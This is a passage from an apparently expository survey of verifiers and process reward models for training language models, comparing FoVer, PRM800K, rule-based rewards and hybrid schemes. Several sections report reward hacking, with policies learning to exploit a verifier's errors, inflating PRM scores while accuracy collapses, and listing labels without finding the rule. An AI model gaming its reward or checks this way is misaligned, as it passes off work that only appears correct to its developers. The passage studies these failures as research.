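Kamoi and colleagues compared FoVer with a verifier that Zheng and colleagues had trained on PRM800K. On the six tasks furthest from FoVer's training data, with seven solutions to choose from, the FoVer verifier based on Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 64.9%, compared with 64.0% for the untrained model and 62.7% for the PRM800K verifier.

Most of the apparent small advantage of formal labels comes from one task. On temporal sequences, the puzzles about when a person was free, FoVer scored 92.4% and the PRM800K verifier 82.0%. Over the other five tasks, FoVer averaged 59.4% and the PRM800K verifier 58.8%. The PRM800K verifier was ahead on exam questions outside mathematics, 62.0% to 60.4%, and slightly ahead on tracking shuffled objects.

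The two verifiers also have different starting points. Kamoi and colleagues list both under Qwen 2.5 7B, but Zheng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version specialised for mathematics. That model could well be worse at puzzles about a person's schedule even before any training on human labels. The other two mathematics-trained verifiers in the comparison also did badly on temporal sequences, at 84.0% and 86.4%.

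The same difference helps PRM800K on mathematics tests. In the first version of their paper, Kamoi and colleagues measured how well each verifier ranked correct steps above incorrect ones on ProcessBench.

| Part of ProcessBench (AUROC) | Untrained Qwen 2.5 7B | FoVer | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.9 | 90.8 | 94.3 |
| MATH | 76.0 | 89.1 | 91.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 74.9 | 84.6 | 91.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 73.6 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
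| Average | 75.6 | 87.6 | 92.0 |

FoVer improved on the untrained model by about three-quarters as much as the verifier trained on PRM800K's human labels did. It used 40,000 labels instead of 800,000, all of them on logical formulas and Isabelle proofs. The PRM800K verifier was still better on every part of the evaluation, most clearly on OlympiadBench. The corresponding table in the revised paper omits the PRM800K verifier.

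In best-of-5 selection over twelve benchmarks, the first version reported averages of 63.3% for FoVer and 62.4% for the PRM800K verifier. Temporal sequences again accounted for most of the difference, contributing 10 of the 11 points summed over all twelve benchmarks. On GSM8K and MATH, the PRM800K verifier was about two points ahead. Human labels on mathematical prose therefore still work better than formal labels on formal text for judging mathematical prose, but neither has shown a dependable advantage in other subjects.

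### Starting from expert grades

A verifier can learn from human judgement without people labelling all of its training data. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a proof verifier trained first on proofs graded by experts and later on proofs labelled without annotators. Its developers produced the later labels by spending more computation on checking each new proof, and they trained the verifier on increasingly difficult proofs. They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs.

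A verifier that writes criticism can learn to invent faults, because any plausible complaint can seem to justify a low grade. The developers countered this with meta-verification, which checks whether the problems the verifier raised are real. LeanPRM's reward ignores the written reasoning and has no such check.

This weakens the argument that human labelling takes too much time. If a modest number of expert grades can start a process that continues without people, a human-based alternative would not need the 40,000 hours above. However, the automatic labels inherit the verifier's errors, and more computation won't correct a mistake it makes consistently. Lean, by contrast, would reject a false formal step every time. No published experiment compares the two kinds of verifier on equal terms, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* is a far larger project than a 4-billion-parameter model trained for 500 updates.

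### What people can label and checkers can't

A checker tests whether a step follows, but readers of a solution also care about other things, the simplest of which is **relevance**. In the pencil problem, any checker would pass "5 + 12 = 17" because it is true, but adding boxes to pencils per box doesn't help solve the problem. An annotator for PRM800K could mark such a step neutral, or negative if it made no sense in context. Judgements of relevance are less stable than judgements of validity. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) separates redundant steps from invalid ones and finds the redundant ones harder to identify, because redundancy is ambiguous.

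People can also judge whether an explanation is adequate for its reader. In one solution from Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4 relied on Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which concerns how evenly certain sequences spread out. The experts objected that it had ignored one of the cases and hadn't said which estimate it was using or how it chose *n*. Lean could expose the missing case if someone formalised the step faithfully. But a formal proof has to supply the estimate, so Lean would accept the completed version without showing that the written solution had left it out. LeanPRM's pairing of sentences with Lean lines reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

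Finally, people can notice that a solution answers the wrong question. Suppose someone shares the 54 pencils between three classes instead of two and writes 54 ÷ 3 = 18. As with the shirt's sale price, a checker can catch this mistake only if the formal version doesn't repeat it. A person who reads the original question sees the mistake at once, without needing a formal version.

No checker can replace human labels for these qualities, but annotators also have the least to appeal to when they disagree about them. A developer could let a checker label the inferences and have people spend their 16 minutes on whether a step is relevant, properly explained and about the problem at hand. None of the verifiers compared here was trained on labels divided this way.

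## Why train a model on a checker's verdicts instead of using the checker as the reward?

If a checker can parse a model's reasoning, it can reward the model directly, without a verifier model. This has worked better than using a trained verifier where rules can determine whether each step is correct. A trained verifier is useful mainly for text that no checker can parse. It is also a fragile reward, because the model being trained, called the policy, can learn to exploit the verifier's errors.

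### Rewarding steps with rule programs

Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, score reasoning steps with rule programs, which they call "verifiable process reward models" although they train no judge. Their task is to rate a clinical trial's risk of bias, meaning the danger that its design or reporting distorted the result. Medical reviewers rate each trial this way before combining the results of several trials. Guidelines set a series of questions, such as whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, and a decision tree turns the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk.

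The policy reads the full paper on a trial and writes its reasoning in steps, each of which names a question and answers it. A program compares these with reference answers, and the reward is

*R* = Σₜ [ *w*ₜ · (right question) + *v*ₜ · (right answer) ] + (right final rating),

where *w*ₜ and *v*ₜ are fixed weights and each bracket scores between 0 and 1. Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several versions of the reward and tested it on 1,846 ratings.

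| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.9% |
| Final rating only | 81.5% |
| Final rating, plus step scores from a prompted language model | 78.2% |
| Final rating, plus step scores from a medical PRM | 76.8% |
| Final rating, plus rule checks of the questions | 83.1% |
| Final rating, plus rule checks of questions and answers | 87.9% |
| Rule checks of questions and answers, without the final rating | 40.2% |

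In Pronesti and colleagues' results, the learned step scores did worse than outcome-only training, though the paper says they did better. The rule checks did help, but the gains on two other test sets were smaller, at 2.1 and 3.9 points. The checks also made the reasoning more consistent. The final rating followed from the model's own answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Kim and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they rewarded individual claims about chess.

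The rule program had an answer key, while the learned judges had to assess the steps themselves, which may account for part of the gap. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the reference answers in that key, so the program compares one model's reading of a trial with another's.

Pronesti and colleagues also prove that their rewards make correct reasoning more likely, on average. The proof assumes that correct solutions receive higher rewards on average than incorrect ones. Any learned verifier that does better than chance also meets this condition, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer rule-based rewards to learned ones.

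*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and learns an explicit program around it. The program combines small components, some rule-based and some partly learned, and checks each component's output against a "contract". For example, one component expands terms in a text. A learned part chooses the terms, and a rule checks that every insertion comes from a fixed dictionary and that nothing else has changed.

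Bhat objects that the PRMs trained by methods such as FoVer are still learned models, so they are opaque and can be gamed, which are problems that programmatic rewards had removed. On a coding benchmark and a tool-use benchmark, models of about 30 billion parameters with learned programs beat models trained by reinforcement learning by 27.8 points on average. But Bhat did not compare the programs with a PRM, so these results don't test the objection. Bhat's method also needs intermediate outputs that a program can check, and Bhat makes no claim about tasks such as summarisation.

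A checker can check prose reasoning directly if the model translates its own steps into formal code. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to write a step, write formal code for it, read the result of running the code, and continue. The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models beat the best earlier methods by 10.4% and 14.2% on average. The reward depends on the format and the final answer, so the formal results guide the reasoning but are not rewarded directly.

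In a preliminary analysis, Cao and colleagues found that formal checks rejected 39.3% of the steps in solutions with the right answer and 52.4% of those in solutions with a wrong one. The first figure seems too high to reflect reasoning errors alone. Even on the hardest olympiad problems, ProcessBench's experts found at least one faulty step in only about half of the right-answer solutions. Mistranslation probably explains many of the rejections.

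Training can still work when the translation is imperfect. Gupta and Joshi report that JURY-RL, which translates a policy's most common answer into Lean and tries to prove it, did almost as well as training on the true answers. In the example they give, JURY-RL averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on the true answers.

### What a learned verifier can read

Methods that use the checker as the reward work partly because they restrict what the policy writes or which problems it gets. *Beyond Outcome Verification* requires a fixed list of questions. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) uses logic problems whose premises come in both ordinary language and formal notation. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) extracts checkable intermediate results from a solution and scores only those,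 not the reasoning around them.

A rule-based checker can reject a correct answer, even a short one, because it is written in a different form from the reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives two examples of equivalent answers: 0.5π and 90°, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes". According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) covers answers that are equations, matrices and other complex expressions. People reviewed 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and the language model o3 disagreed about such an answer, and o3 was right in 94% of them.

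A learned verifier also needs no formal input once it is trained. It can score text that can't be run, such as a proof sketch or the bug analysis in a model's attempt to write a software test. These are the strongest reasons to train one, and they apply equally to selecting solutions and to rewarding a policy. Rewarding a policy is much harder, because the policy changes in response to the scores.

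### Random errors slow learning

Write ρ⁺ for the rate of missed errors and ρ⁻ for the rate of false alarms. If a verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0, a sound solution earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a faulty one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

the same factor by which random noise in training labels weakens what a verifier learns.

A verifier that misses 20% of errors and rejects 10% of sound solutions has *J* = 0.7. If it scores a large group of solutions to one problem, half of them sound, the sound ones receive an average reward of 0.9, the faulty ones 0.2, and the whole group 0.55. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each solution's reward with the group average. On average, sound solutions score 0.35 above it and faulty ones 0.35 below, whereas a perfect verifier would put them 0.5 above and below. The learning signal is therefore 70% as strong as with a perfect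 verifier, though GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes this figure slightly.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens over a whole training run. If *p* is the share of faulty solutions, they find that it changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, *p* shrinks towards 0. If *J* is 0, training has no direction, and if *J* is negative, faulty solutions take over. Rad and colleagues confirmed the boundary at *J* = 0 by training a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards.

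In this theory, noise changes the speed of learning but not the model's eventual performance. Real training stops after a fixed budget, so slower learning also means a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi quote results from the same experiments in which clean rewards led to a score of 20.8. At *J* = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most mistakes were false alarms and 14.6 when most were missed errors.

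Missed errors do more damage in best-of-K, where selection happens only once. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove that if a share *s* of solutions is sound and the verifier raises no false alarms, the chance of selecting a sound solution approaches

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)ρ⁺)

as K grows. For *s* = 0.3 and ρ⁺ = 0.2 this is 68%, however many solutions one draws. False alarms alone impose no such limit, because with enough solutions the verifier eventually accepts a sound one.

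Some naturally occurring errors behave like random ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied policies rewarded by weak unit tests. Of the programs, 8.82% passed the weak tests but failed a stricter suite, and close to half of these really were faulty. The problem did not grow during training, which is what the theory predicts for a positive *J*.

### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

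A policy can learn to trigger a verifier's errors if they depend on how a solution is written rather than occurring at random. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts every faulty solution with a certain feature, and 1% of faulty solutions have that feature. At first, ρ⁺ = 0.01 and *J* = 0.99, so a test of the verifier before training would show almost no errors. On hard problems, where the policy rarely finds a sound solution, this feature may be the easiest way to earn a reward, so training makes it more common. Once every faulty solution has it, ρ⁺ = 1 and *J* = 0.

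Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which Egashira and colleagues planted flaws of this kind in an arithmetic checker. The policy's success rate was 85.6% with clean rewards, 0.6% with one flaw, and 64.3% with another. The policy did not exploit a third flaw, which produced a reward only half the time. The harm from an error therefore depends more on how easily the policy can find it and how reliably it produces a reward than on how often it occurs at the start of training.

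Learned verifiers seem to have many such errors. Gupta and Joshi report a result from *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a PRM's score served as the reward. *VeriGate* shows that when a policy trains on combined PRM scores in this way, the scores rise but the answers do no better on a rule-based check.

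Random errors would not explain this collapse. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues report the same 31.2% for a policy of this size trained with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. On PRMBench, that PRM accepts 95.4% of correct steps and 69.3% of faulty ones, so *J* is about 0.26. If its errors were random and as common in the policy's own solutions as on PRMBench, training would still improve the policy, but slowly.

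They then retrained the PRM to rank a correct next step above an incorrect one. The retrained PRM accepted 47.1% of faulty steps, which raised *J* to about 0.40, and a policy trained on its scores reached 42.5% on GSM8K. Missing fewer errors improved the policy, but its score was still far below 71.1%.

Other experiments have found similar failures. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), the same PRM reduced a policy's accuracy by 36.5 percentage points, to 4.3%. The policy had almost stopped marking its final answers in the required format, so the 4.3% may understate its ability to solve the problems. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the PRM's scores kept rising after the policy's success rate began to fall. Training several PRMs on different parts of the data did not help, because all their scores rose together.

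Learned rewards sometimes work. *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM improved Mistral-7B on GSM8K more than an outcome reward model did. The Qwen PRM in the failed experiments learned from roll-outs and a larger model's judgements. Labels from a solver or proof assistant might make a PRM harder to exploit, since better labels should reduce its errors on text similar to its training data. But a policy in training can produce text unlike anything in that data, and even perfect labels don't guarantee that the PRM will score such text correctly.

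### Checkers that test the wrong thing

Direct checkers can also fail if they test something easier to check than the real goal. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Helff and colleagues in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether a model's answer gave the right labels. Models trained on this reward learned to list the labels without finding the rule, in one case on up to 74% of hard tasks. The reward and the answers' true quality began to diverge after about 250 training steps. A stricter checker, which tests whether an answer still works when the task is restated in an equivalent form, kept the two close.

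This checker applied its rule exactly, so better accuracy would not have helped. People who design a direct reward have to know what to test, and a policy may find a gap in the tests before they do. But the gap here was in a rule that people could read and fix, unlike a PRM's errors.

A model can also learn the wrong habit from a reward even when the checker's verdicts are almost always right. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to refute false conjectures. They made each of their 4,707 conjectures by removing a condition from a true theorem, and kept 201 for testing. For example, every bounded monotone sequence converges, but removing "monotone" makes the statement false, as the sequence (−1)ⁿ shows. For each conjecture, a Python program checks whether a proposed object meets the remaining conditions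 and violates the conclusion.

They compared two rewards. One gives partial credit for meeting the remaining conditions and for a readable format, and penalises giving up. The other depends on whether the conclusion fails, with a penalty for unreadable answers. The formulas give these rewards for the sequence example.

| Response | Partial credit | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| (−1)ⁿ, bounded and does not converge | 1.00 | 1 |
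| *n*, does not converge but is unbounded | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1/*n*, bounded but converges | 0.35 | 0 |
| "None" | −0.20 | 0 |

Over four training runs, the two rewards worked about equally well for finding counterexamples, with success rates of 49% for partial credit and 46% for the outcome-only reward, compared with 30% for the untrained model. Zouak and colleagues then gave the models true theorems in the same format, for which the right answer is "None". The model trained with partial credit recognised 33% of them, and the model trained with the outcome-only reward recognised 66%.

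As the table shows, partial credit makes a failed attempt such as 1/*n* score higher than answering "None", so the policy learned always to propose something. The training conjectures were also all false, so "None" was always wrong. The gap nearly disappeared when the models faced an explicit true-or-false question. The outcome-only reward has a different flaw, which is that it gives full credit for *n* even though *n* is not a counterexample. In one run, about 9% of test answers from the model trained with this reward were of this kind.

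Checker errors did not cause the difference. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the checker's decisions and agreed with 97.7% of them. Partial credit for steps worked well in the medical task, where every step had a right answer and the policy had no reason to abstain. Rewarding progress is dangerous when the correct answer is that no solution exists.

### Policies trained on checker-taught verifiers

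The central question for FoVer and LeanPRM is whether training a policy on their scores would improve it or make it collapse. Their published tests cover only judging and selecting solutions. No experiment seems to have trained a policy against step labels from a solver or proof assistant, although one may exist because this literature is growing fast.

The closest case with step labels is the process reward model that Gan and colleagues trained partly on the results of program runs. Its score improved their policy only when they restricted the score to tests that program runs had confirmed.

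Aggarwal and colleagues report more encouraging results, though their model judges whole answers. They first train a language model as a judge, using rewards that a program can verify, and then use its comparisons of several answers to reward a policy. This worked better than rule-based rewards on mathematics and physics problems, including some whose answers are hard to check by rule. A judge trained on answers from the policy it would later score beat both a judge trained on other answers and a larger model that was only prompted. This suggests that a judge needs to learn from the kind of text it will score.

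### Keeping the checker in the loop

A developer can combine the two rewards so that the checker limits the damage a learned verifier can do. Agrawal, Liu and Huang use the checker's verdicts as the reward whenever a group of sampled solutions contains both right and wrong answers. They use a process reward model only when every answer is wrong, because the checker then gives every solution the same reward and GRPO gets no training signal. All-wrong groups are common on hard problems. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of failing all eight attempts. Before training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model produced no correct answer in its group for 45.6% of MATH problems.

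In such a group, *VeriGate* adds each step's PRM score to those of all later steps, then compares the sum with the group's average. If three steps have PRM scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their sums are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The comparison cancels any bias that shifts or rescales all the sums for a problem equally, but not a bias towards particular solutions. The sum also tends to favour longer solutions. Agrawal, Liu and Huang report average accuracy gains of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

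Other hybrids use the learned score only to distinguish among successful solutions. Yang and colleagues' Posterior GRPO rewards good reasoning about code only if the finished program is correct. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) found that adding PRM scores directly to the reward gave lower accuracy than GRPO without them. It therefore uses drops in the PRM's score to identify which correct answers have doubtful reasoning.

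Adding a PRM's reward to the checker's is less dependable. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a policy exploited a PRM that served as the only reward. Adding rewards from a checker fixed this, but training still collapsed after 365 steps when the weight of the PRM's scores was doubled. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, adding the outcome reward did not prevent the collapse, but the same PRM did no harm when it only estimated a baseline for the outcome reward.

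All these methods leave the PRM unchanged while the policy's outputs move away from the text the PRM was trained on. Yang and colleagues describe two systems that also update the verifier. PRIME derives step rewards from outcome labels, so it needs no separate step labels, and it keeps updating its reward model on the policy's new solutions. RL Tango trains the policy together with a verifier that writes out its judgements, and rewards both according to outcomes.

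Such corrections may need to be frequent. In the experiment with planted flaws, Egashira and colleagues alternated the flawed checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every ten training steps turned a permanent plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every two steps. PRIME and RL Tango also get their corrections from final outcomes, not from a check of each step. If two errors cancel out and the answer is right, the check meant to correct the verifier will count the faulty solution as a success.
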